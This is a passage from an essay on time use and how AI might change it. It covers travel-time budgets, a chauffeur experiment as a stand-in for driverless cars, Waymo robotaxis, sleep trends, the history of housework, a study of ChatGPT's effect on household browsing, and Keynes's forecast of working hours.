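| Employed, did not work that day | 58.5 | 38.3 | 141.7 | 94.7 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| Not employed | 48.3 | 27.3 | 106.9 | 63.3 | 27.1 | 25.9 |

People without jobs cut their travel by 21 minutes, a larger percentage drop than among workers. Their shopping outside the home fell from 34 minutes a day to 12. Remote work cannot directly explain these declines, but online shopping and habits left over from the pandemic probably can. Some of the change may also come from differences in who was out of work each year. The pandemic changed many things at once, so none of these surveys isolates the effect of remote work.

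The hour of daily travel failed as a budget, because over four years neither Americans in general nor the people of Minneapolis–St. Paul made up for the travel they had lost. It did better as a typical value. England is still within the range of 54 to 102 minutes that Hunter-Batal and colleagues forecast, and the United States probably is too. If Americans were still traveling about 71 minutes a day before the decline, as the 1995 survey found, a loss of 12 minutes leaves 59.

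Average travel time in Minneapolis–St. Paul fell below the range. People who worked that day averaged only 54.4 minutes, and everyone else traveled much less, so the average for all adults must be below 54. This does not refute the forecast, because the range was meant for whole countries and includes paid travel, a single region varies more than a country does, and Levinson dropped the days of people who made any trip longer than two hours. But it does suggest that average travel time has no fixed minimum of an hour. People may have some wish to get out of the house, judging by the extra walks in England, but it was not strong enough to bring Americans back to their old total.

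The last two columns of the table suggest that travel time per hour away from home is a better quantity to hold fixed than total travel time. It barely changed while the total fell by more than a third. The ratio isn't constant over decades either. For people who worked that day, it rose from about 9 minutes per hour in 1970 to 12 in 2019, although the change in survey method may account for some of the increase. For a forecast of five or ten years, it still looks much safer than the total.

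### If AI moves more of life into the home

If forecasters hold daily travel time fixed at an hour, they would predict that people who do more at home with AI will find other reasons to go out. If they instead hold travel time per hour away from home fixed, they would predict that people will travel less as they spend less time out. After 2019, the second prediction was right in Minneapolis–St. Paul and roughly right for the country. Nationally, travel fell by about 14 minutes for every hour people cut from activities outside the home, compared with about 17 minutes during the slow decline from 2003 to 2019.

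If AI cut another 51 minutes a day from Americans' activities outside the home, their travel would fall by about another 12 minutes, to about 47 minutes a day. That is roughly Morocco's level, the lowest in the 43-country comparison.

Each hour of office work that moved home reduced travel by about 12 minutes, because a worker makes one journey for a whole day at the office. Each hour of shopping or visiting that moved home reduced it by about 25 minutes, because people make a separate trip for a short errand. AI agents that order groceries, or chatbots that replace appointments, could therefore reduce travel more for each hour moved home than software that makes it easier to work from home.

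AI could also change average travel time without changing anybody's habits. In 2023, people without jobs traveled half as long on a given day as people who worked that day, so a loss of jobs would lower the average. If AI took over desk work that people now do at home, and those people found jobs in hospitals or on building sites instead, commuting would grow. So far there is little effect to measure. The share of Americans working at home rose by only one percentage point from 2022 to 2025, as chatbots spread, and travel time in England rose between 2023 and 2024.

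### Chauffeurs as stand-ins for driverless cars

Driverless cars, by contrast, encourage people to spend more time travelling. They make each minute of travel less of a burden because a passenger can work, rest or sleep, though they leave the reasons to travel unchanged and are not necessarily faster. Hunter-Batal and colleagues therefore guess that average travel time will rise from 1.3 hours a day to 1.6.

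Surveys are an unreliable way to test this because they ask people how they would use a car they have never had. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) instead gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a free chauffeur for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and the household still paid for fuel, tolls and parking. Households could send the chauffeur out alone to pick up a parcel, or send the car home to avoid a parking fee. The researchers tracked adults with a phone app and cars with GPS during the chauffeur weeks, the week before and the week after.

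The households' vehicle miles rose by 60 percent and their trips by 25 percent. The chauffeur was alone in the car on most of the extra trips.

| Change in the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Without trips by the chauffeur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +60% | +33% |
| Miles by all means of travel | +44% | +21% |
| Number of trips by all means | +25% | +3% |

The 3 percent rise in trips was not statistically significant. People went out about as often as before but went farther, and the average trip with a household member in the car grew by about a mile. An earlier pilot with 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area found 82 percent more miles in the chauffeured car and 58 percent more vehicle trips.

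Harb and colleagues report miles and trips, not minutes, so the experiment does not directly test whether travel time is fixed. But the differences between households are a useful clue. If travel time were fixed, people who already went everywhere by car should travel about as far as before, since the chauffeur was no faster than they were. People who took buses, cycled or walked should go farther, since a car is faster. The results were close to this. Excluding empty trips, total miles rose by 1 percent in the 22 households that relied on cars and by 42 percent in the other 21. One participant, who had a disability and could not drive, cut the trip to work from an hour on public transport to half an hour by car, and roughly doubled the miles traveled for social activities.

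Families with children drove 10 percent fewer miles with a family member or friend in the car, perhaps because their schedules were the fullest. Households that already drove more than 243 miles a week drove only 5 percent more.

Older participants' vehicle miles, by contrast, rose by 121 percent, or by 101 percent without the empty trips. Five of them had said beforehand that a health condition or anxiety limited their driving at night or on highways. The strain of driving had limited these people's travel, and the chauffeur removed that strain. Together, the two results suggest that driverless cars will change travel time little for busy people who already drive, and a lot for people who find driving hard.

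The numbers could be too high. Two thirds of the participants said they could not wait for driverless cars, and 88 percent had a bachelor's degree, against 29 percent of the region. A third said they moved some activities into the chauffeur week, although their travel before and after did not differ significantly. Six of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks drove less in the second, which suggests that some of the excitement wore off. The numbers could also be too low, because 70 percent said they would have used a real driverless car more, and about half said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable. A week is also too short for anyone to move farther out, which might be the largest effect of making travel time less of a burden.

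### Robotaxis in late 2026

People can now ride in driverless cars but can't yet own one. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts its fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and cites a report that it wants 8,000 by the end of the year. Waymo serves 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

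Waymo's rides are still a tiny share of all travel. The average American made more than four trips a day in 1995, and at that rate a population of about 340 million makes more than nine billion a week. Waymo carries about 1.4 passengers per ride, so fewer than one American trip in ten thousand is in one of its cars. At the same number of rides per car, a fleet of 20,000 would carry only about one in three thousand. In February 2026, 5 percent of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In Los Angeles, one of Waymo's main markets, a USC Schaeffer Center survey found that 5 percent of residents had used a driverless car in the past year and 28 percent had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft.

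Driverless services are still too small to have a visible effect on national travel data, so the only place to look for one is among their riders. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. The 268 who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025 averaged 22.8 rides on all services in the first half of 2025 and 25.3 in the first half of 2026. The 9,493 who never used it went from 12.9 to 11.4. If the Waymo users had cut back at the same rate as the others, they would have taken about 20 rides, so the difference is about five rides in six months, or one every five weeks.

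That is weak evidence for extra travel. The Waymo users chose to try the service and were already unusually heavy customers. Receipts also don't show whether a ride replaced a bus trip, a walk or a drive in the person's own car, or was a trip that would not otherwise have happened.

Robotaxi rides are also a poor test of how people respond when travel time becomes less of a burden. Waymo's average California ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and the rider pays a fare. Being able to sleep or work matters most on long commutes, which usually use freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas, and it stopped them everywhere in November 2026 after California banned its cars from freeways because they had driven into construction zones.

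### Two forecasts for driverless cars

Suppose everyone in the town from the last section, where people travel for 70 minutes a day at 30 km/h, drives alone and then switches to a driverless car of the same speed. If travel time is fixed, they still travel for 70 minutes and cover 35 km, and gain only the ability to do other things on the way. If the freed time leads them to travel more, in the proportion that Hunter-Batal and colleagues guess, they travel for 86 minutes and cover 43 km.

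Neither assumption covers the cars that drive around with nobody in them. In the Sacramento experiment, 18 percent of all vehicle miles in the chauffeur weeks were empty. Waymo's share is much higher. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that its cars had a passenger for about 54 percent of their miles in California from August 2023 to December 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026, by Hubbard's figures, the empty share was 47.9 percent. (Taxis with human drivers have the same problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40 percent for services like Uber.)

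| Assumption | Travel time per person | Distance per person | Car distance, 18% empty | Car distance, 48% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, each person driving alone | 70 min | 35 km | 35 km | 35 km |
| Driverless, travel time fixed | 70 min | 35 km | 43 km | 67 km |
| Driverless, freed time adds travel | 86 min | 43 km | 53 km | 83 km |

The first row has no empty driving, so its last two columns are the same. Going from fixed to freed time adds 23 percent to the traffic, while going from the Sacramento share of empty miles to Waymo's adds 57 percent. A planner who predicted travel time correctly would still misjudge the traffic badly without a good estimate of how much the cars drive empty, which depends more on parking fees, fleet size and regulation than on how long people are willing to sit in a car.

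## Sleep, housework and free time

People travel for about an hour a day. Forecasting how they will use the time AI saves them also requires knowing how much the other 23 hours can change.

### The average human day

Fajzel and colleagues found that meals and washing take about as long in poor countries as in rich ones. They also estimated how humanity as a whole, including babies and pensioners, spends its day on average. They had data from 145 countries, but only 52 had both a time-use survey and employment statistics. Six had only the survey and 87 only the employment statistics, so the team filled the gaps with data from the same region. Most surveys leave out children, so the team modeled the days of people under 18 from school enrollment, child labor figures and time-use studies in ten countries.

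The team then sorted every activity, paid or unpaid, by what it is meant to achieve. Cooking dinner at home and cooking in a restaurant both count as food preparation. At least three people independently categorized each activity.

| What the activity is for | Hours a day | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and rest in bed | 9.1 | Sleep, naps, illness |
| People's own bodies, minds and experiences | 9.4 | Meals, media, washing, childcare, school |
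| Changing the physical world | 3.4 | Farming, cooking, building, cleaning |
| Organizing and moving | 2.1 | Travel, freight, shopping, trade, government |

The largest category of waking activity takes 4.6 hours, or about 31 percent of the waking day. It includes screens, reading, games, socializing and doing nothing.

People in rich countries have more of this free time, spend less time growing food, and spend about 0.4 hours a day more on trade, finance, law, government and shopping. Food preparation takes about 0.9 hours per person per day in poor and rich countries alike, although the rich ones have better stoves, dishwashers and ready-made food. Together, food preparation, meals, travel and washing take 4.5 hours a day, or 30 percent of waking time, and the team found no effect of national wealth on the time spent on them.

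### Has sleep become shorter?

Many people believe that modern life has shortened sleep. *Sleep and Cardio-Metabolic Disease* repeats a well-known estimate that Americans slept 9.0 hours a night in 1910 and 7.5 in 2014. If that is right, technology has already shortened sleep by an hour and a half, and AI could shorten it further.

*Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies* (Yetish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015) used motion-sensing wristbands to track the sleep of 94 people living without electric light, drawn from the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia. Average sleep in these groups ranged from 5.7 to 7.1 hours, close to the low end for industrial societies. People in the three groups stayed up an average of 3.3 hours after sunset and rarely napped. The San and Tsimane slept 53 to 56 minutes longer in winter than in summer,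 while a study in Berlin, where winter nights are almost nine hours longer than summer ones, found a difference of only 18 minutes.

*Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment?* (Samson and McKinnon, 2025) combined 54 studies that measured sleep with wristbands or brain recordings, covering 5,101 people in 21 countries. It estimated that people sleep 7.1 hours a night in industrial societies and 6.4 in non-industrial ones. People in industrial societies were asleep for 88 percent of their time in bed, compared with 74 percent elsewhere. Dividing sleep by these percentages gives roughly 8.1 hours in bed for industrial societies and 8.7 for the others. People in non-industrial societies therefore seem to spend longer in bed but sleep less, which Samson and McKinnon attribute to less secure and less comfortable places to sleep. The comparison includes only ten non-industrial populations,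 three of them foragers, and the ranges for the two kinds of society overlap widely.

Comparisons between neighbors suggest that electric light delays sleep, and whether people also sleep less probably depends on how early they have to get up. *Sleep patterns in Amazon rubber tappers with and without electric light* reports that workers with electric light at home went to bed 40 minutes later on work days than those without it, and said they slept 7.5 hours instead of 8.0. Both groups got up at about the same time because they started work at the same time. In *Comparison between an African town and a neighbouring village*, sleep in the town was later but no shorter than in the village.

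Researchers who compare decades instead of societies mostly find no long-term decline in sleep. Youngstedt, Goff and colleagues (2016), in *Has adult sleep duration declined over the last 50+ years?*, collected 168 studies of measured sleep in 6,052 healthy adults from 1960 to 2013 and found no trend in any age group. Despite the large sample, this evidence is limited because the volunteers were not typical of the population, most studies left out women or did not report them separately, and many took place in laboratories that set the length of the night. But a loss of one or two hours would have been hard to miss, since that is at least as large as the difference in sleep between young adults and the elderly.

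People in Britain seem to have slept longer in 2015 than in 1974. *Sleep differences in the UK between 1974 and 2015* (Lamote de Grignon Pérez, Gershuny and colleagues, 2018) compared the only two national diary surveys there that recorded lying awake in bed separately from sleeping. Average sleep rose from 7 hours 23 minutes to 8 hours 6 minutes. People went to bed about half an hour earlier and got up about a quarter of an hour later, and employed people gained as much sleep as everyone else. The 1974 diaries had no entries between 2 and 5 a.m. because the BBC, which ran the survey, broadcast nothing then, so the researchers had to fill in those hours.

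Some groups did lose sleep. In *Changes in self-reported sleep duration with age*, Hublin, Haasio and Kaprio (2020) found that self-reported sleep fell among Finnish adults of all ages. The average for men fell by 11 minutes, from 7.57 hours in 1975 to 7.39 in 2011. *Trends in Nurses' Sleep* reports that nurses lost about 29 minutes of sleep between 1985 and 2022, more than half of it after 2019.

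### Sleep and the limit on waking attention

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 9.03 hours of sleep includes sleeplessness. It is about an hour above the British figure, which excludes sleeplessness, and about two hours above the measured figure for industrial societies. Diaries overstate sleep even when sleeplessness is excluded, because people record when they went to bed and got up but do not notice every time they wake. Youngstedt and colleagues put the usual gap between reported and measured sleep at 30 to 60 minutes. The American survey also covers teenagers, who sleep longer than adults.

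Americans reported sleeping 8.76 hours on weekdays and 9.68 on weekends and holidays. Since they sleep 55 minutes longer on days off, they could probably sleep longer on weekdays too. Work schedules limit weekday sleep, so people might well sleep more if AI did much of the work.

People can use AI only during their waking hours, which come to 15 a day in the American diaries and nearly 17 by the measured figure for industrial societies. The two-hour difference is mostly time awake in bed, when a person can't do much but can easily look at a phone. The changes and differences in average sleep described above are mostly under an hour. A shift of 45 minutes, about the size of the British increase, would change 15 waking hours by 5 percent. Sleep is therefore a good quantity to hold fixed when forecasting how much time people can give to screens, chatbots or anything else, as long as the forecaster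 uses the same kind of sleep figure throughout.

### The housework paradox

Housework is the closest precedent for AI in the home, because machines took over much of it within a few decades. Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) compared American surveys from the 1920s to the 1960s. Women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in 1924 and about 55 in the 1960s, although most homes by then had electricity, running water and a washing machine.

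Vanek found that time spent on laundry had even gone up. Families owned more clothes and washed them more often. If washing by hand takes four hours and a family does it once a week, a machine that cuts each wash to one hour saves no time once the family washes four times a week. The same thing happens when a clerk uses the time saved on each letter to answer thirty letters instead of six.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan added that many household machines saved labor for people other than the housewife. Gas stoves spared men and boys from chopping and carrying wood, but somebody still had to cook. Women used washing machines to do laundry that families had once sent out or left to a servant. Shops stopped delivering, and women drove to the supermarket instead. Cowan's account explains why hours of housework could stay the same even without a rise in standards,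 since the housewife took over work that other people had done.

The economist Valerie Ramey reworked the old surveys in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She found that women of prime working age did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men's weekly housework rose by 13 hours over the century. Averaged over the entire population, time spent on housework rose slightly.

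Ramey's and Vanek's findings are compatible, because Vanek's constant describes women without paid jobs, and their share of all women shrank. Women with jobs did about half as much housework. A similar difference exists today among American adults living with children. In 2025, those without a job did 3.1 hours of household activities a day, and those with one did 1.7. A forecaster in 1925 who held the hours of full-time housewives fixed would have been right about them for forty years but would have overestimated the housework of women as a whole. Appliances may have helped women to take jobs, but wages, schooling and family size changed over the same period, so the surveys alone can't show how much of the later decline appliances caused.

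### Do men and women work equally long?

In *Total Work, Gender and Social Norms* (2007), the economists Michael Burda, Daniel Hamermesh and Philippe Weil added paid and unpaid work together in time diaries from 25 countries. In rich countries without a Catholic majority, men and women worked almost the same total hours on average. Most of the economists, sociologists and members of the public they surveyed believed that women worked longer. The three economists explained the equality by a social norm about how much work is fair.

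The American figures for 2025 come close to this. Total work in the table is the sum of the four rows above it.

| Hours a day, Americans aged 15 and over, 2025 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and related activities | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Household activities | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Shopping and services | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Caring for and helping others | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Total work | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| Sleep | 8.93 | 9.13 |
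| Leisure and sports | 5.58 | 4.76 |

Counting paid and unpaid work together, women work 15 minutes (4 percent) a day longer than men, although men do an hour more of paid work. Total work is therefore nearly equal, but men have 49 minutes more free time. About half of that gap comes from the 25 extra minutes women spend on sleep and personal care.

The pattern fails in poorer countries, where women work longer than men in total, and the gap tends to be larger the poorer the country. It also fails in rich Catholic countries. Even in the United States, equality depends on what the survey counts as work. American adults who live with a child under 13 have the child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else, and 1.9 of these hours count as leisure. If women do more of this care than men, as they do of direct childcare, they work longer in total than the table shows.

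Forecasters could still cautiously assume that men's and women's total work, paid and unpaid, stays equal in rich countries. If AI cut men's paid work by an hour a day and women's by half an hour, men would have to take on more of the housework to keep the totals equal. Ramey's figures for the twentieth century fit this, as men did more at home while women did less. But a norm that kept totals equal while both sexes had plenty of paid work might not hold after a large loss of jobs.

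### Free time and what fills it

Americans gained some free time in the twentieth century, though less than the arrival of washing machines, cars, frozen food and computers might suggest. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) found that between 1965 and 2003 men's leisure rose by about six to nine hours a week, mostly because they did less paid work. Women's rose by about four to eight hours, mostly because they did less housework. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) estimated that leisure per person had risen by only four or five hours a week since 1900, or around 40 minutes a day.

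The content of free time changed more than its amount. Television took up most of the free time gained after 1965 and still made up half of Americans' leisure in 2025. Games and leisure computer use took up another 37 minutes a day, up from 25 in 2015, bringing the screen share of leisure to more than 60 percent. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 spent 1.5 hours a day on games and computers. The actual screen share may be higher, because the survey counts texting and video calls as telephone calls and records only people's main activities.

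Total leisure also varies by age, from 3.9 hours a day for people aged 35 to 44 to 7.4 for those aged 75 and over, so an aging population can raise the average on its own. A ten-year forecast can reasonably hold total leisure within an age group nearly fixed, but not how people divide it among television, games, friends and chatbots.

### What households did after adopting ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on AI in the home. It uses browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, which the research company Comscore collected through software that panel members agreed to install. A language model sorted about 160,000 websites into productive ones (such as search engines, shops and school platforms), leisure ones (such as social networks) and mixed ones (such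 as YouTube).

The team worked out how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely take over, such as Wikipedia or Quizlet. They then compared changes from 2022 to 2024 in 42,886 households, matched by age, income and city. Simply comparing households that used ChatGPT with those that did not could have been misleading, because someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT and looking for work at the same time, even though ChatGPT did not cause the job search.

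Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing rose by about 4 percent more than that of other households, and their productive browsing did not change. If ChatGPT caused the whole 4 percent, and only in those extra 2.5 households out of a hundred, it raised their leisure browsing by an estimated factor of about 4.5. The estimate for productive browsing, which includes time on ChatGPT itself, is a rise of 1 percent.

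These estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95 percent interval for leisure runs from an increase of about 10 percent to an increase of about eighteenfold. The interval for productive browsing runs from a fall of almost two thirds to nearly a tripling, so "unchanged" means only that the data show no clear direction. The factor of 4.5 for leisure is also hard to believe. At the end of 2024, 16 percent of the households had ever used ChatGPT, and it accounted for 0.4 percent of all browsing time. If users browsed about as much as everyone else, they spent about 2.5 percent of their browsing time on it, which is very little to have caused such a large change.

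The direction of the effect is more credible. Exposed households were no different from others in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened mainly in 2024, when use was growing fast. Households that adopted ChatGPT did a smaller share of their browsing on search engines and news sites and a larger share on games. In the half hour around a ChatGPT visit, people spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar people who never used it, so they were mostly not using ChatGPT for entertainment.

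### Does ChatGPT repeat the housework story?

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the time saved on leisure. If they are right, this contradicts the pattern in housework, where families used washing machines to do more washing. But the browsing records don't show time moving from productive tasks to leisure. The numbers in the table are invented, for a household that starts with 100 minutes of browsing and does productive tasks twice as fast with ChatGPT.

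| Minutes of browsing | Productive | Leisure | Mixed | Total | Productive tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Saved time goes to leisure | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Pattern in the browsing records | 60 | 50 | 20 | 130 | 120 |

Productive browsing stayed about the same while total browsing rose. If people had moved the saved time to leisure on the same computer, productive browsing would have fallen and the total would have stayed the same. The additional half hour in the last row must have come from something outside the records, such as television, the phone, sleep or chores away from the computer. ChatGPT may have shortened some of those chores, but the team had no data on phones or on anything people did offline.

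The team reaches its conclusion through a model. They used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households divide extra time online. Leisure browsing grows faster than total time online, and productive browsing grows almost as fast as the total. If leisure browsing rose as much as they estimate, productive browsing should also have risen a great deal. It did not, and in the model the difference comes from a 76 to 176 percent gain in efficiency on productive tasks. This gain could explain why productive time did not rise, but not where the additional leisure hours came from.

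If the efficiency estimate is right, households finished roughly two to three times as many productive tasks in the same time. This is almost exactly what happened with housework, where Vanek's housewives got more washing done in unchanged hours. ChatGPT users presumably looked up, wrote and compared more. The only difference is the rise in leisure, and its source is unknown. To find out whether households did get more done, researchers would have to measure both the time they spend and what they produce, such as the number of job applications they send or products they compare before buying one.

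The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much shopping or paperwork for people. The survey of American time use gives a rough limit on the time such agents could save. In 2025 the average American spent about 10 minutes a day on managing the household, 18 on buying goods and 12 on homework and research. If AI halved all three and standards did not rise, people would gain 20 minutes a day, increasing their leisure by about 6 percent. Cleaning, cooking, laundry and gardening take 88 minutes a day, and software without a robot can do little of that work.

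## Hours of paid work before generative AI

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast of how people would use the time that machines save them. He predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, and suggested that they might then work fifteen hours a week. With a few years to go, his forecast looks about right for American income but far too low for hours.

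### What Keynes held fixed

Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting them puts them ahead of their neighbors. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energy to something other than earning. If people want a limited amount and each hour of work produces more, they need to work fewer hours.

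Keynes based the fifteen-hour week on judgment, not calculation. He believed that most people would need some work to be contented, proposed sharing out whatever work remained, and thought three hours a day would be enough. He also assumed no major wars and no large growth in population. For people to become eight times as well off while the working week fell from 47 hours to 15, each hour of work would have to produce about 25 times as much.

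Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, compared the forecast with the American record. Output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then stopped falling and was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. If Americans had cut that week to 15 hours and still produced as much per hour, output per person would be about three times the 1929 level instead of eight.

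Keynes also wrote that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the usual effort. He underestimated the change in farming. Farmers and farm laborers made up nearly half of American workers in 1870 and barely 1 percent by the time Friedman wrote. Later generations took other jobs instead of working less. By Friedman's time, more than a third of American workers were professionals or managers, and more than two fifths had clerical, sales or other service jobs.

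### Why higher pay can shorten or lengthen the week

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, and the wage rises to $25. An hour off now costs $25 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But the worker could also earn the old $800 in 32 hours, and so can afford more free time (the income effect).

A hypothetical tax of $200 a week, introduced on the day of the raise, separates the two. Forty hours then bring in the same $800 as before, so the worker is no richer, but each extra hour pays more. If the worker goes up to 43 hours, the three extra hours are the substitution effect. If the government then drops the tax, the worker is $200 a week richer and takes some of that as free time. The table shows four possible responses, with invented numbers.

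| After the raise to $25 | Income effect | Hours a week | Pay a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution effect is stronger | −1 hour | 42 | $1,050 |
| The two effects cancel | −3 hours | 40 | $1,000 |
| Income effect is stronger | −7 hours | 36 | $900 |
| Worker wants no more than before | −11 hours | 32 | $800 |

Keynes expected people to move toward the last row. Economists can't tell from the theory which row is right, so they have to look at what people did as wages rose.

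### The record since 1870

*The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) compiles the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside agriculture in eleven European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Hours per week | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven European countries | 65.9 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 42.5 | 38.7 |
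| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| All fourteen countries | 64.3 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

The working week became shorter in all these countries, though not at a steady rate. It shrank by about 0.3 percent a year before 1913 and 0.35 percent a year after 1950, but more than a third of the total decline came between 1913 and 1929. Some of that drop may reflect a change of source, because the figures before 1913 come from surveys of individual workplaces and most of the later ones from International Labor Organization statistics, which lean toward manufacturing. But many governments also set legal limits on working hours between the wars.

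Huberman and Minns found that politics affected working hours even earlier. In Europe before 1913, hours fell more where a larger share of men could vote. After Belgium introduced universal male suffrage in 1893, it passed a series of laws that shortened the work week. In the United States, a steady flow of immigrants willing to work long hours gave employers little reason to offer shorter ones.

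### Why the American week stopped shrinking

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. The typical family did not get its share of the growth in output per person. The median family's income, adjusted for inflation, grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 0.3 percent a year after that. In 2013 dollars, the hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers outside agriculture rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, and was $20.13 in 2013. If workers shorten their week when their wages rise, these workers had no reason to shorten it after 1973.

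The best evidence for this view is that the week stopped shrinking at about the time median income growth slowed. Friedman also uses timing to argue against other explanations, which hold that people may mind long hours less because work has become less exhausting and dangerous and many now find their friends and identity there. Americans had already been moving from farms and factories to offices for decades before 1970, while the week kept shrinking.

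Inequality does not explain why well-paid people still work so much, since they received most of the growth and so should have cut their hours the most. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) found that in most countries workers with higher wages work shorter hours, but that in the richest countries they work as long as workers with lower wages, or longer. Keynes's relative needs offer one explanation, since people who work to stay ahead of others never have enough. Friedman also cites habit and social comparison as partial explanations.

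Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, reject the premise that people choose shorter hours as they grow richer. They attribute the differences in hours between countries to schooling, pensions, paid leave and overtime rules. Hours are also shorter where labor taxes are high, but this link disappears once Gethin and Saez account for labor regulation and for how many people work under formal contracts. Their explanation fits the gap that opened between Europe and the United States after 1970, and the long weeks in Singapore, which is also rich. It is harder to test than a wage effect, because richer countries tend to adopt such rules, and higher incomes may be partly why voters ask for them.

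### A slow fall as a rule

For decades, most macroeconomists assumed in their models that the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel exactly, so hours of work stay constant as wages rise. They did so because wages in the United States had risen steadily while free time per person showed no trend. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the postwar United States is an exception. Across countries and over the long run, hours worked per person fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year.

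They replace the constant with a rule:

hours after = hours before × (output per hour after ÷ output per hour before)^(−ν)

The number ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν is zero, hours never change, which is the old assumption. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.4 percent a year, ν is about 0.2. Doubling output per hour then cuts a 40-hour week to just under 35 hours and raises consumption by 74 percent, so people take most of the gain as goods and the rest as time.

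In the model, people mind an hour of work more when they consume more. Their dislike of work depends on hours multiplied by consumption raised to the power ν/(1−ν), an exponent of one quarter when ν is 0.2. With that exponent, once consumption has doubled, people dislike working about 34 hours as much as they disliked working 40 before. In the 2016 working paper, Boppart and Krusell prove that only preferences of this general form let hours fall at a steady rate while output and consumption grow at steady rates.

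Under this rule, with ν at 0.2, output per hour has to rise about 300-fold for the work week to fall from 47 hours to 15. At 2 percent growth a year from 1930, that takes nearly 290 years, so the fifteen-hour week would arrive around 2220. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much.

Two other sources give similar values. Bick and colleagues found that adults work fewer hours in countries with higher output per hour, with a difference that corresponds to a ν of 0.15. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) summarizes a worldwide reconstruction by Marie Andreescu, Thomas Piketty and others. In it, yearly hours fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025, while output per hour rose from about €0.70 to €16, which implies a ν of about 0.13. Under these three values,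 hours fall by 9 to 13 percent when output per hour doubles.

WID.world reports that people used 35 to 40 percent of the rise in productivity for extra leisure. This is consistent with hours falling by only a third since 1800 while output per hour rose 23-fold. Someone who still worked 3,200 hours at today's productivity would produce €51,200 a year instead of €33,600. The €17,600 difference is about 36 percent of what that person could have gained since 1800 by working the same hours.

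The rule has weaknesses too. Boppart and Krusell compare 25 countries since 1870 using data from the economic historian Angus Maddison. According to Huberman's *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, Maddison assumed that every country had British working hours in the nineteenth century. Boppart and Krusell note that Huberman and Minns provide similar data, but those data include the sudden drop between 1913 and 1929. The rule also fits poorly in the United States, which has the best records. Given an eightfold rise in output per hour, it predicts a week of about 31 hours, but Friedman reports 38.5.

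The most serious objection is that the model may have the wrong cause, because it assumes people choose their own hours. If hours fell mainly because workers won the vote and parliaments limited the working day, a new rise in productivity will shorten the week only if similar political changes occur.

### Poor countries and rich countries

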